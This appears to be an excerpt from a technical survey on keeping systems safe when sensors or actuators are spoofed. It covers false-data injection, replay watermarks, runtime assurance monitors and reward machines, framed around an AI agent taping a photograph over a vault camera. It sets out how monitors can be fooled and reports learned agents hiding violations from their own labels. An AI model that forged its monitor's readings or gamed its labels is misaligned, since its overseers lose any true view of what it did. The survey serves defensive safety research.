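An attacker may also interfere with *actuators*, the motors and valves that carry out a controller's commands. This changes the state itself, so the defender can no longer predict the next state from the commands. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) builds on *strong observability*, meaning that the readings determine the state even if some inputs are completely unknown. With at most r spoofed inputs and q spoofed sensors, the defender can recover the state, possibly after a delay,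 exactly when the system is strongly observable whichever 2r inputs are unknown and whichever 2q sensors are removed. The factor of 2 arises as before, because two competing explanations of the readings can involve different sets of spoofed inputs and sensors.

The limit of one half applies only to sensors. In some systems the defender can recover the state even if the attacker controls every actuator. For example, if three thermometers measure a tank directly and at most one is spoofed, the defender can work out the temperature no matter who controls the heater. In the power-network simulations of Fawzi and colleagues, the number of generators under attack also made little difference to the decoder. But a defender who knows the state may still be unable to correct it. Fawzi and colleagues note that when actuators are under attack, there is generally no controller that stabilises the system.

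An agent that can steal the diamond from a vault is like an attacker who controls an actuator, and one that can tape a photograph over the camera lens is like an attacker who controls a sensor. Enough intact sensors would reveal the theft to the vault's owner, even if they could not prevent it.

### What is settled and what the theorems assume

In their October 2026 survey, *Sparsity in control problems*, Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues consider the theory well established for estimating the state from a batch of past readings. Estimating the state as each new reading arrives is still an active area of research. They report that, even for attacks that add the same false amount at every step, a full analysis with noise is missing and extending the methods to nonlinear systems is an open problem.

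A constant attack can look exactly like a different state. If an attacker adds 4 to every reading from the cart's only position sensor, the readings match those of a cart 4 units further along. The survey gives the general rule that readings alone cannot separate the state from a constant attack if A has an eigenvalue of 1, as the cart's does. The false amounts in Liu's example were also constant, so all three candidates had the correct speed and differed only in position.

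All of these results assume a known model. A decoder uses A to compare readings from different times, so if the cart brakes but the model doesn't include braking, intact sensors will appear to contradict one another. Engineers can derive A and C for a power grid from physics, but writing down equations for a vault with a capable agent inside is much harder.

The theorems also assume a limit on the number of spoofed sensors. Ballotta and colleagues show why the problem has no unique solution without that limit. Over T steps, p sensors provide pT equations, but the unknowns are the n numbers in the state and the pT possible changes to the readings. For the cart with three sensors and two steps, there are six equations and eight unknowns. More sensors or more steps would add as many unknowns as equations.

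The readings cannot establish this limit on the number of spoofed sensors. If the tank is at 5 degrees and an attacker sets two of the three thermometers to 9, a decoder that allows for one spoofed sensor returns 9 and classifies the intact thermometer as spoofed. The owner needs some other reason to believe that the attacker controls at most one, such as separate locks or separate wiring. If ten cameras send their images over one cable, an attacker who can reach the cable can forge all ten.

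If an agent can alter everything its monitor reads, q equals p. The agent can produce the readings of any state, so every state remains plausible, whether or not it contains the diamond.

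## Control theory: attacks that pass every check, and safe action despite them

Power engineers checked meters for bad readings decades before anyone proved how many spoofed sensors a system can tolerate. Their standard check compares the readings with the predictions of a grid model. It catches most faulty meters, but an attacker who knows the model can choose false readings that pass.

### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

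Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from a simplified linear model of the grid. A control centre has a list z of meter readings and wants to know the state x. The two are related by

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes what each meter measures and e contains the meters' errors. The centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then looks at the *residual* z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad.

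Suppose power reaches a town over two lines. Each line has a meter that reads its flow, and a third meter reads the total. The true flows are about 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Readings | Estimated flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest meters | 2.1, 2.9, 5.3 | 2.2, 3.0 | 0.17 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the third meter | 2.1, 2.9, 8.3 | 3.2, 4.0 | 1.91 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first and third meters | 5.1, 2.9, 8.3 | 5.2, 3.0 | 0.17 |

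The check catches the first attack and passes the second, although the second makes the estimate of one flow wrong by 3. In general, the attacker picks an error c for the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate then moves by exactly c, and the two changes cancel:

new estimate: x̂ + c

new residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

In the table, c is (3, 0) and Hc is (3, 0, 3). The false readings match what untampered meters with the same errors would give if the flows really were 5 and 3. No other test on the same three readings can tell these cases apart unless the control centre has further information, such as which flows are likely.

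An attacker who controls only one of these meters cannot do this, because any change in the flows shows up on at least two. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites the general rule that a defender can detect attacks on any s sensors exactly when the system is s-sparse observable. Correcting them requires twice as much redundancy, or 2s-sparse observability. For example, without noise, readings of 2, 3 and 8 prove that a meter is wrong, but the true flows could be 2 and 3, 5 and 3, or 2 and 6, depending on which meter it is.

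Liu and colleagues point out that the attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to know H, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage, and experienced operators might notice something odd.

### Recordings and watermarks

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later feeds them back in place of live ones. The attacker does not need to know H. If the system is running steadily, the recording has the same distribution as untampered live readings, so a detector that uses only the readings can do no better than chance.

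*Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) develops a remedy that Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in 2009. The controller adds a small secret random signal, called a *watermark*, to its commands. The watermark affects live sensor readings, so a recording shows the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one.

Suppose a controller holds a tank near 5 degrees. Each minute it adds a random amount w to the heater's command, which changes the next temperature by w, and outside disturbances change it by v. The controller knows w, so it predicts a reading of 5 + w. A recording contains an earlier watermark w′ and an earlier disturbance v′. The residuals are

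live: (5 + w + v) − (5 + w) = v

replayed: (5 + w′ + v′) − (5 + w) = v′ + w′ − w.

If v has variance σ² and w has variance s², the live residual has variance σ² and the replayed one has variance σ² + 2s². Without a watermark, s is zero and the two variances are equal. If s equals σ, a replay triples the variance, which soon becomes obvious with repeated readings.

The watermark makes control worse. In this example, it raises the variance of the tank's temperature from σ² to σ² + s², so setting s equal to σ doubles the variance. Halving s limits the increase to a quarter, but a replay then raises the residual's variance by half instead of tripling it. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) reduce the loss of control performance by limiting how often the controller adds the watermark during normal operation. Their best policy compares the estimated probability of an attack with two thresholds.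 Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi (2019), in *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead design a detector whose residual becomes unstable under a replay while the system itself stays stable.

The watermark works because the monitor has the current value of w as well as the readings. It fails if the attacker can work out the echo and forge it. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) finds that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme misses attackers who infer the system's model. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) notes that earlier designs assume an attacker who does not use live access to the communication channels to build false outputs, and proposes a watermark for attackers who can access some of the commands and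 readings.

In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a malicious sensor. The actuator adds random values that the sensor does not know, and a test based on these values ensures that the sensor cannot significantly distort its readings without being detected. This requires an honest actuator.

The owner of a vault could try the same thing by switching a lamp on and off at random. A photograph taped flat over the lens would not show the changes in light. But an agent inside the vault can see the lamp too, and could brighten and dim its picture to match.

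### Runtime assurance

A system can sometimes stay safe even when nobody can determine its state. In *runtime assurance*, engineers let an untrusted controller, such as a neural network that nobody can verify, run a system but keep a simpler, verified controller as a fallback. A monitor switches to the fallback when the state approaches the edge of the safe region.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Yasser Al-Eryani asks under what conditions such a monitor still works when an attacker controls some of its sensors and can also influence the untrusted controller. The main example is a mobile phone network with six cells in a ring. The state is how far each cell's load is from its target, on a scale where a deviation of 1 means overload. Six of the monitor's measurement channels depend on reports from handsets, which an attacker might own. Two others are counters inside the base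 stations, which handsets cannot forge.

The monitor could guarantee safety by never letting the untrusted controller run, so the theorem concerns monitors that interrupt the controller only after the state has left a *trigger set*, a region well inside the safe one. With no measurement noise, such a monitor guarantees safety against attacks on any q channels exactly when the system is 2q-sparse observable with respect to the safety-relevant output. This means that after any 2q channels are removed, any two states that can't be distinguished using the remaining channels must have the same values for the quantities that define safety, though they may differ in other ways.

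If the condition fails, the attacker can construct two trajectories with identical measurements, one safe and one unsafe. These are the two worlds from the proof by Fawzi and colleagues, with a hidden difference that affects safety. Because the model is linear, the attacker can make that difference large enough for one trajectory to leave the safe set. Since the measurements are identical, a monitor that must not interrupt the safe trajectory can't interrupt the unsafe one either.

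In Al-Eryani's simulation, the load left the safe set at step 16 and eventually reached 52.9 times the limit. A monitor that treated the system as if it were on the safe trajectory never intervened.

This attack requires an untrusted controller that can create the hidden difference and an attacker with an accurate model. In the example, creating the difference was impossible when only one or two actuators were available. With a model error of 1 per cent, the attack left detectable traces in 92 per cent of random trials, and with an error of 0.5 per cent, in 76 per cent.

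### Asking only the safety question

Under the theorem, a system can tolerate more attacked channels when safety depends on less of the state. If all six loads matter, the example network tolerates one attacked channel. If the operator only needs to prevent overload in one particular cell, or in two cells on opposite sides of the ring, the network tolerates two attacked channels. If only the total load matters, it tolerates three, because the attacker's hidden changes shift load between cells without changing the total.

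The gain depends on the network and on the safety requirement. Requirements on three of the six cells left the limit at one. Al-Eryani also tested 32 networks of different shapes. Using total load instead of all the individual loads raised the limit in 78 per cent of them, but never in those where the cells formed a one-way chain.

### Trusted sensors

Adding a sensor that the attacker cannot influence may help much more than adding an ordinary one. With two trusted counters, the example network tolerates one attacked channel. With three, it tolerates two attacked channels if the attacker could be anywhere, and all six handset channels if the attacker can reach only handsets. The three counters determine the whole state by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the handsets when we know the attacker cannot reach the counters.

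Placement also matters, and spreading counters out is not always best. In one comparison on the ring, the system could tolerate two attacked channels when the two counters were neighbours, but only one when they were on opposite sides. The reverse could be true on a different network, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for each network.

Agreement among untrusted sources cannot replace a trusted sensor. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scores five software agents by how well their messages match what the other agents expect. When the agents reasoned correctly from forged readings, they agreed with one another, and no trust score fell below 0.48 even as the load reached 35 times the limit. The monitor did catch an agent that was simply wrong, dropping its score from 1 to 0.02.

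### The attacker who forges nothing

An attacker who owns enough phones can put real load on a cell, and the phones will report it accurately. Authentication does not help, because every message is genuine. Al-Eryani's theorems do not cover this attacker, who changes the state rather than the readings. The monitor detects the overload and switches to the fallback as intended, so safety depends on whether the fallback can handle the load. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added up to two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five.

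The camera's image of the photograph in the vault would also carry a valid digital signature. But that image misleads the monitor about the diamond, so a camera with a photograph in front of it counts as a forged channel.

Some channels fall between trusted and forgeable because an attacker can influence them only to a limited extent, such as an average calculated honestly from reports that the attacker chose. Al-Eryani treats this influence as extra noise with a known limit. The example network can tolerate an influence of about 0.13 on every handset channel at once.

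### Monitors that consider every plausible state

A *set-valued monitor* keeps the whole set of plausible states and hands over as soon as any of them lies outside the trigger set. The true state is one of them if there is no noise and the attacker controls no more channels than assumed. The monitor therefore cannot miss a real departure from the trigger set. Al-Eryani compared several monitors under the same attack, with a safe limit of 1:

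| Monitor | Hands over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one plausible state, which the attacker selects | never | 52.9 |
| Uses a least-squares estimate | step 14 | 0.77 |
| Hands over when the plausible states disagree | step 5 | 0.23 |
| Set-valued | step 13 | 0.58 |
| Set-valued, but with out-of-date states | step 18 | 18.5 |

The least-squares monitor also kept the system safe here, but it is not guaranteed to do so under other attacks. The last row shows the result when the monitor does not carry the decoded states forward to the present.

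The set-valued monitor pays for safety with interruptions. An attacker who makes a dangerous state plausible can force a handover when nothing is wrong. Noise makes this worse by enlarging the set. Suppose the total noise over the window is at most v̄, and let γ measure how strongly a change in the safety-relevant output shows up after the removal of any 2q channels. Two plausible states can then differ in that output by at most 2v̄/γ. If the untrusted controller should be free to run whenever the output is below τ₀, and the monitor hands over at τ, there are no unnecessary handovers exactly when

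τ₀ + 2v̄/γ ≤ τ.

In one configuration, γ is 0.913, τ₀ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3, so v̄ can be at most about 0.046. If γ is zero, the set can be unlimited in size, and the attacker can keep the system in fallback permanently.

Engineers need an accurate model to calculate these limits. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the network, the exact test showed that the network could tolerate three attacked channels, although the correct number was one. Small fitting errors had made hidden changes look slightly visible, but real noise would have covered them. Requiring a minimum value of γ gave the correct answer.

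### Choosing an action that is safe in every case

Runtime assurance assumes that the fallback can return the system to safety. At each step, a *secure safety filter* lists the plausible states and looks for actions that are safe in all of them. Among those actions, it picks the one closest to what the ordinary controller proposed.

"Safe" here means more than staying within the limits for one step. The filters use a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or more inside the safe set. In Tan and colleagues' linear version, the action must satisfy

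h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

for every plausible current state. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary, and has no connection with Al-Eryani's γ.

Whether such an action exists depends on how the system moves. Suppose a cart must stay between −10 and 10 on a track. Two sensors read −6 and 6, and one of them is spoofed. On level ground, a push u moves the cart by u, so any push between −4 and 4 keeps it within the limits for the next step, whichever sensor is right. Now suppose the track runs over a ridge, so that the cart's distance from the centre doubles at each step before the push is added:

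if the cart is at 6: 12 + u ≤ 10, so u ≤ −2

if the cart is at −6: −12 + u ≥ −10, so u ≥ 2.

The controller now has to act on readings that are as ambiguous as before. The two possible positions require opposite pushes, so no push works for both.

There is also no safe action if the plausible states extend without limit in a direction that affects the safety condition. Tan and colleagues prove that a safe action exists exactly when the plausible states are bounded in every such direction and a single input satisfies the condition for all of them. Such an input always exists if the controls can move every safety quantity independently. This guarantee does not apply to the cart, because any push away from one limit is a push towards the other.

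A filter can still succeed without an advance guarantee. In one simulation, three of a vehicle's eight sensors were spoofed, and the readings left four plausible starting states. The controller kept all the resulting trajectories within the limits without identifying the correct starting state.

Listing the plausible states can take too long for a controller that must react quickly. In later work on linear systems, Tan and colleagues avoid the listing by adding up the worst case for each independent part of the state, without checking whether any plausible state combines these worst cases. If none does, the filter is more cautious than necessary. It then interferes more with the ordinary controller and may find no acceptable action when the exact filter would. In a simulation with 11 sensors, five of them spoofed, this filter kept the system safe with a larger margin than the exact filter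 did.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the approach to nonlinear systems. In their simulation, a vehicle had to stay within a band while a remote controller steered it using two position readings, both spoofed. Without a filter, the vehicle left the band while the controller's readings showed it following the intended path. An onboard filter that also used three honest readings kept it inside. With s spoofed sensors, the paper guarantees that a safe action always exists if the system is 2s-sparse observable, since only one state is then plausible. If the system is only s-sparse observable, as in this simulation, safety is guaranteed only while the filter can find a safe action.

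A vault owner with no trustworthy sensor can still lock the door every evening, which is sensible whether or not a thief is nearby. But if the readings are also consistent with the diamond already being gone, no action can guarantee "always diamond". A filter can help prevent a loss, but the owner cannot use it to find out whether one has happened.

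## Formal methods: requirements over the hidden state of a known model

The vault's owner wants the diamond itself, so the most direct remedy is to define *d* by the diamond instead of the camera and have the agent maximise the probability that "always diamond" holds. To calculate that probability for each policy, the designer needs a model that specifies the hidden states, the effects of each action and the probability of each reading in each state.

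### The product of the process and the automaton

The hidden state alone does not show whether "always diamond" has already failed, because a thief may have taken the diamond and returned it. The standard solution is to combine the process with the automaton for the formula. Each state of this *product* is a pair (s, q), where s is the hidden state and q is the state of the automaton. After action *a*, its transition probabilities are

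p((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L labels hidden states and δ is the automaton's transition rule. The vault has four hidden states and its automaton has two, "intact" and "lost", which makes eight pairs. The vault can reach only six of them, because the automaton leaves "intact" as soon as the diamond is gone.

The agent sees neither half of the pair, but it can update a belief over pairs in the usual way. The probability that a policy satisfies the formula is the agent's average final belief in "intact" under that policy. This is 0.9 for guarding and 0.4 for taping, so the agent gains nothing by taping over the lens.

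### Requiring confidence as well as success

An owner may want the diamond to be safe and also want to know that it is safe. *Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) introduced a language that can express both requirements. Its formulas use two kinds of basic statement. A *state predicate* is a set of hidden states, and it holds when the actual state is in the set. A *belief predicate* is a condition on the belief state, such as a limit on its *entropy*. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for a yes-or-no question it ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for even odds.

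For one night, the owner could require

○ (D ∧ H(b_D) < 0.5).

Here ○ means "at the next step", D is the set of hidden states in which the diamond is present, and H(b_D) is the entropy of the belief about D. In words, the diamond is there in the morning, and the uncertainty about its presence is below half a bit.

Guarding satisfies this formula with probability 0.9, because a "diamond" reading through a clear lens removes all doubt. Taping never satisfies it, even on nights when the diamond survives, because the belief stays at 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. These figures assume an observer who knows what the agent did. An owner who considers the two actions equally likely has a belief of 0.68 after a "diamond" reading, with an entropy of 0.90 bits, so the formula fails for both actions. The operator K ("the system knows that") gave a similar result, but K requires certainty, whereas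 with a belief predicate the owner can choose how much confidence is enough.

Jones and colleagues tested the logic on a simulated rescue robot that had to find survivors in two rooms and move them out of unsafe ones. The formula required every survivor to be safe and the entropy about each room to be low. One version of the robot changed rooms on a fixed schedule, while the other stayed in a room until its uncertainty about that room had dropped. In 250 trials, the average calculated probability of satisfying the formula was 0.855 for the first version and 0.992 for the second. The survivors were actually safe at the end in 86 per cent of trials with the first version and 91.6 per cent with the second. The two measures differ slightly because the robot can satisfy the formula before the last step, but the second version's calculated probability was still well above its success rate.

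### The cost of finding a policy

Jones and colleagues' algorithm evaluates a finished run. It lists every sequence of hidden states that fits the actions and readings, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. The list can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Jones and colleagues left the harder problem of searching for a good policy to future work.

A computer could in principle try every policy over a fixed number of steps, but there can be too many to try in practice. If the agent chooses between guarding and taping on each of seven nights, and can base each choice on all the readings so far, it could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 different situations. That gives 2¹²⁷ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁸. Without a time limit, the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Jones and colleagues cite a 2003 proof of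 this by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon.

A common compromise is to search only among *finite-state controllers*, which have a fixed number of memory states. At each step, the controller uses its memory state and the latest reading to choose an action and its next memory state. For the vault, a deterministic controller with two memory states faces four combinations of memory and reading, with four possible responses to each, so there are only 4⁴ = 256 controllers to compare. Combining one of them with the eight-state product gives a 16-state system with no choices left to make, so a computer can calculate exactly how likely it is to satisfy the formula. But the best small controller may do worse than a policy that remembers more.

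### Putting an adversary in the model

In *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (2020), Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues used finite-state controllers for a system under attack. A defender tries to satisfy a temporal logic formula and an adversary tries to prevent it. Both act at each step, each sees only its own observations, and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next hidden state. The defender commits to a policy first, then the adversary learns it and chooses the most damaging response. If the owner plans to inspect the vault in person on half of all nights, chosen at random, the adversary knows the plan but not which nights the inspections will fall on.

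The method combines the hidden state, the automaton and the two controllers into one Markov chain. For the vault, with two memory states per controller, the chain would have 4 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 32 states. Satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching certain groups of states that the chain never leaves. The algorithm first searches for controllers that give the defender some chance of success. It then raises that chance by *value iteration*, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If the result is too low, the designer can give the defender more memory.

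The formulas concern infinite runs, which do not suit every requirement. If guarding fails one night in ten, every policy satisfies "always diamond" with probability 0, so the method cannot rank the policies.

In this model, the defender's readings depend only on the hidden state. To include the photograph, the designer must add "lens covered" to the state and "tape up a photograph" to the adversary's actions. The defender's policy then accounts for the possibility of that action. The method limits the adversary to controllers of a given size and offers no protection against actions the designer did not list.

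### Reward machines with uncertain labels

Designers often have no complete model, only a sensor or classifier that guesses which propositions hold. A single wrong guess can make the task impossible to express. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, by Verginis and colleagues, gives an example on this grid, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering an obstacle square:

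| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | coffee | | empty, but the sensor reports an obstacle | |
| Row 2 | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

Two routes pass through the coffee square to column 3 of row 1. The first then goes right and down to the office, and should be rewarded. The second goes down and then right to the office, but should not be rewarded because it crosses a real obstacle. The sensor gives both routes the same labels: nothing, coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. No reward machine that reads these labels can reward only one of them. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* also shows that some errors are harmless. For example, mistaking water for coffee makes no difference if the task accepts either.

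The paper's algorithm keeps a probability for each label in each square and updates it with every reading. It converges to an optimal policy if its most likely labels eventually become correct and each training episode is long enough. For n squares and a machine with m states, an episode is long enough if it has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹(m + 1) − 1 steps, which is 10,239 for the ten-square grid and a four-state machine. Much shorter episodes were enough in tests on 75 house floor plans, where the agent learned its task with at most 1,000 steps per episode, even when the researchers picked the sensors' error rates at random. However, the simulated sensors made errors at exactly the rates the algorithm assumed.

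#### Keeping track of the machine's state

Li and colleagues study an agent that gets true rewards in training but never sees the true labels. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP over pairs of world state and machine state, the same product as before. They also prove that the choice of label estimator does not change which policy is best, so an agent cannot raise its true expected reward by fooling its own estimator. In their experiments, however, some agents learned to behave as though they could.

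They compared three ways of tracking the machine's state. The simplest treats the most likely label as true. Another, *independent belief updating*, uses the probabilities of the labels but treats each guess as fresh evidence. In the third, a network learns to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. The three tasks in the table were a toy mining problem and two grid worlds with image observations:

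| Task | Most likely label | Independent updating | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | digs in a worthless square that it rates 60 per cent likely to hold gold, then leaves | digs again and again in the same square | digs in several squares |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | reverses through the crossing, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
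| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave | does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |

The agent in the traffic task has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light while reversing. Since the light is red less than half the time, the simplest tracker labels the agent as not having run a red light. The agent has found an action that keeps its violation out of its own labels, much as the photograph hides a missing diamond.

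The kitchen failure comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new one-in-three chance that the chore is done, so after t steps the agent's belief that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps that belief is 0.98, but the correct probability is still one in three.

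In these tasks and in one with a simulated robot car, an agent using the learned belief did nearly as well as one given the true labels. An agent that relied only on memory and ignored the structure of the task made little progress in any of them. For the mining problem, the researchers set the label probabilities by hand, and their version of the third method ignored repeat digs in the same square. For each of the other tasks, they trained the estimators on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour that included the true labels and machine states.

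*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, varied the size of the errors in the mining task. Using the most likely label worked well while the errors were small, but failed as soon as one square crossed the 50 per cent threshold. The paper concludes that simple methods tend to exploit errors in their own model.

#### Learning the machine from noisy labels

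Parac and colleagues consider an agent that does not know the reward machine either. Their method, Prob-IRM, turns each noisy record into ten label sequences, sampled according to the label probabilities. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that fits most of them, giving more weight to sequences that come up often. The agent trains with this machine, and the method learns a new one if the machine's predictions too often differ from how episodes end.

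They tested Prob-IRM in the office grid and in a continuous world where the agent must touch coloured balls in a given order. In the main tests, the sensor for the first step of the task was right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. They compared Prob-IRM with a handwritten machine, an earlier learning method that assumes its labels are correct, and a recurrent network with no machine. Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks and came close to the handwritten machine, except on the hardest task at 80 per cent, where it did worse. The earlier learning method solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but got much worse with noise. The recurrent network solved none of the office tasks. It eventually learned two of the three ball tasks, more slowly than Prob-IRM.

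With 80 per cent sensors, Prob-IRM performed well when the agent had to visit up to three places in order. Performance fell at four places and collapsed at five, because successful runs with no label errors become rarer as tasks get longer.

### Errors that the agent can choose

These results are good evidence that agents can cope with accidental sensor errors. They do not carry over to tampering, because each method depends on something an agent with a photograph can change.

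The known model includes the camera's error rate. Suppose the owner has tested the camera and found that it shows "diamond" 99 per cent of the time when the diamond is there and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. Each "diamond" reading then multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If the agent tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and the diamond has a 0.4 chance of still being there, one reading raises the calculated probability to 0.93 and three raise it above 0.999, although the correct probability is still 0.4. The algorithm in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* can get this right only if its error rates change when the agent covers the lens.

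Prob-IRM would have the same problem, since it trains the agent on the reward expected under its belief about the machine's state. In the office example of Parac and colleagues, one signal from the coffee detector means a 65 per cent chance of coffee. Their update rule treats further signals as independent, so five in a row would raise the belief to 1 − 0.35⁵, or over 99 per cent. If an agent could stand in front of a picture of a coffee machine and then a picture of an office, it would collect most of the reward without delivering any coffee.

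A learned belief avoids this in principle, because the network sees the agent's actions and could learn that "diamond" means little after taping. But it can learn this only from examples. If putting up the photograph takes ten particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, an agent acting at random would manage it about once in a million attempts, so two thousand random episodes would probably include no example. For two of their tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the network on the agent's own behaviour, which would eventually include any trick the agent used, but this required true labels for those runs too.

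The experiments also assume that somebody knows the real outcome. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent learns for certain whether it has reached the goal, for example from a human supervisor who can judge this accurately. An owner with such a supervisor could just ask the supervisor whether the diamond is in the vault.

### When the model leaves out the photograph

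A designer who supplies the whole model needs no true labels from past runs. The main objection to this approach is that the designer has to describe correctly how the sensors can go wrong. Control theorists can protect a system without listing the possible attacks, as long as they can limit the number of spoofed sensors. Here the designer has to anticipate the photograph and anything else a capable agent might do to the camera.

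Leaving something out of the model does not always bring back the incentive to tamper. Suppose the model correctly gives an unguarded diamond a 0.4 chance of surviving but omits that a photograph can fool the camera. The agent will still guard the diamond, because guarding makes it more likely to survive. But if a thief puts up a photograph, the agent will be certain that the diamond is there and will not raise the alarm.

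The result is worse if the designer took the survival rates from old camera footage. On every night when someone had taped up a photograph, the footage would show a diamond in the morning. The model would therefore give taping a survival rate of 1 and guarding a rate of 0.9. An agent that maximised the probability of "always diamond" over hidden states would tape up the photograph, even if the product, the belief updates and the policy search were all correct. Adding a belief predicate would not help, since under this model the agent would be certain of success. Somebody would have had to open the vault and look on those mornings to get the correct figure of 0.4.

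## Goals defined over a world model that the agent learns

The owner of a real vault cannot list every state the vault could be in or every trick that could fool the camera. An agent that learns its own model might discover some of those tricks, including the photograph. But the designer then has to write a goal that refers to a model the agent has not learned yet.

### From history to model to utility

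Hibbard proposed a method with two steps, as a remedy for the delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. First, the agent infers a model from its history h of actions and observations. It picks the most probable program,

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce those observations in response to those actions. The prior ρ(q) halves with every extra bit of program length, so it favours simple models. Second, the agent averages its utility over the sequences of internal states z that the chosen model q₀ could have gone through:

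u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

In the vault example, z records whether the diamond is there. If the owner values a present diamond at 1 and a missing one at 0, u(h) is the probability that the diamond is there, given everything the agent has done and seen.

One of Hibbard's examples has a hidden bit s that takes a new random value every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent guesses the next value of s at each step and earns 1 if it is right. Normally it observes s directly, but it can also replace the observation with any value it likes. An agent that watches s is right on three steps out of four and guesses at random on the fourth, so it averages

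(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If the agent always replaces the observation, it never learns s and averages 0.5, so it does better by watching. If the designer had defined the goal on the observation instead of s, the agent could have made the observation match its guess every time and averaged 1.

The agent first has to learn that the hidden variable s differs from the observation, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a separate utility function that rewards it for learning the environment. If the agent overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. An agent could learn about the diamond in the same way, by taping up a photograph and taking it down again. Cohen's agent used a similar test, with a sheet of paper in front of a display, but went on to pursue the reading. Hibbard's agent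 pursues s because its designer defined the goal on s.

Hibbard argues from two examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions do not affect the hidden variables, so it never has to choose between improving the world and observing it. The agent's reason to keep observing also depends on the environment being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. Such an agent would have no reason to forge its readings or to keep the lens clear for the owner.

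Another limit is that the goal may not pick out the right part of the learned model. The designer writes a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and the agent looks for a matching structure in its model. Hibbard's specification for the hidden bit was "the environment variable that is observed". If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. A specification may also match several things. Pictures of the diamond, for example, could match a photograph as well as the diamond itself. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but leaves the matching procedure to other research.

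### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse a general form of this proposal, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. In the vault example, an agent that tapes up the photograph still earns only 0.4, because its belief state includes the fact that it did so.

A belief state only summarises the agent's past actions and observations, so it cannot show whether the diamond survived a night when a photograph was taped over the sensor. A learned belief state may also leave out information that the history contains. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the task's state only if some possible future observation would reveal that state. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the positions of the real ones still matter for prediction. If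 nobody could ever remove the photograph or open the vault, a model could predict every future reading perfectly without representing the diamond.

The reward function also has to interpret the belief correctly. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. What an agent does about this depends on how it plans:

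| Kind of agent | How it plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the inconsistency | It expects its later actions to follow whatever model it has by then | It may have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model (Claim 8) |
| Ignores the inconsistency | It plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions | It has no instrumental goal to influence its model (Claim 9) |

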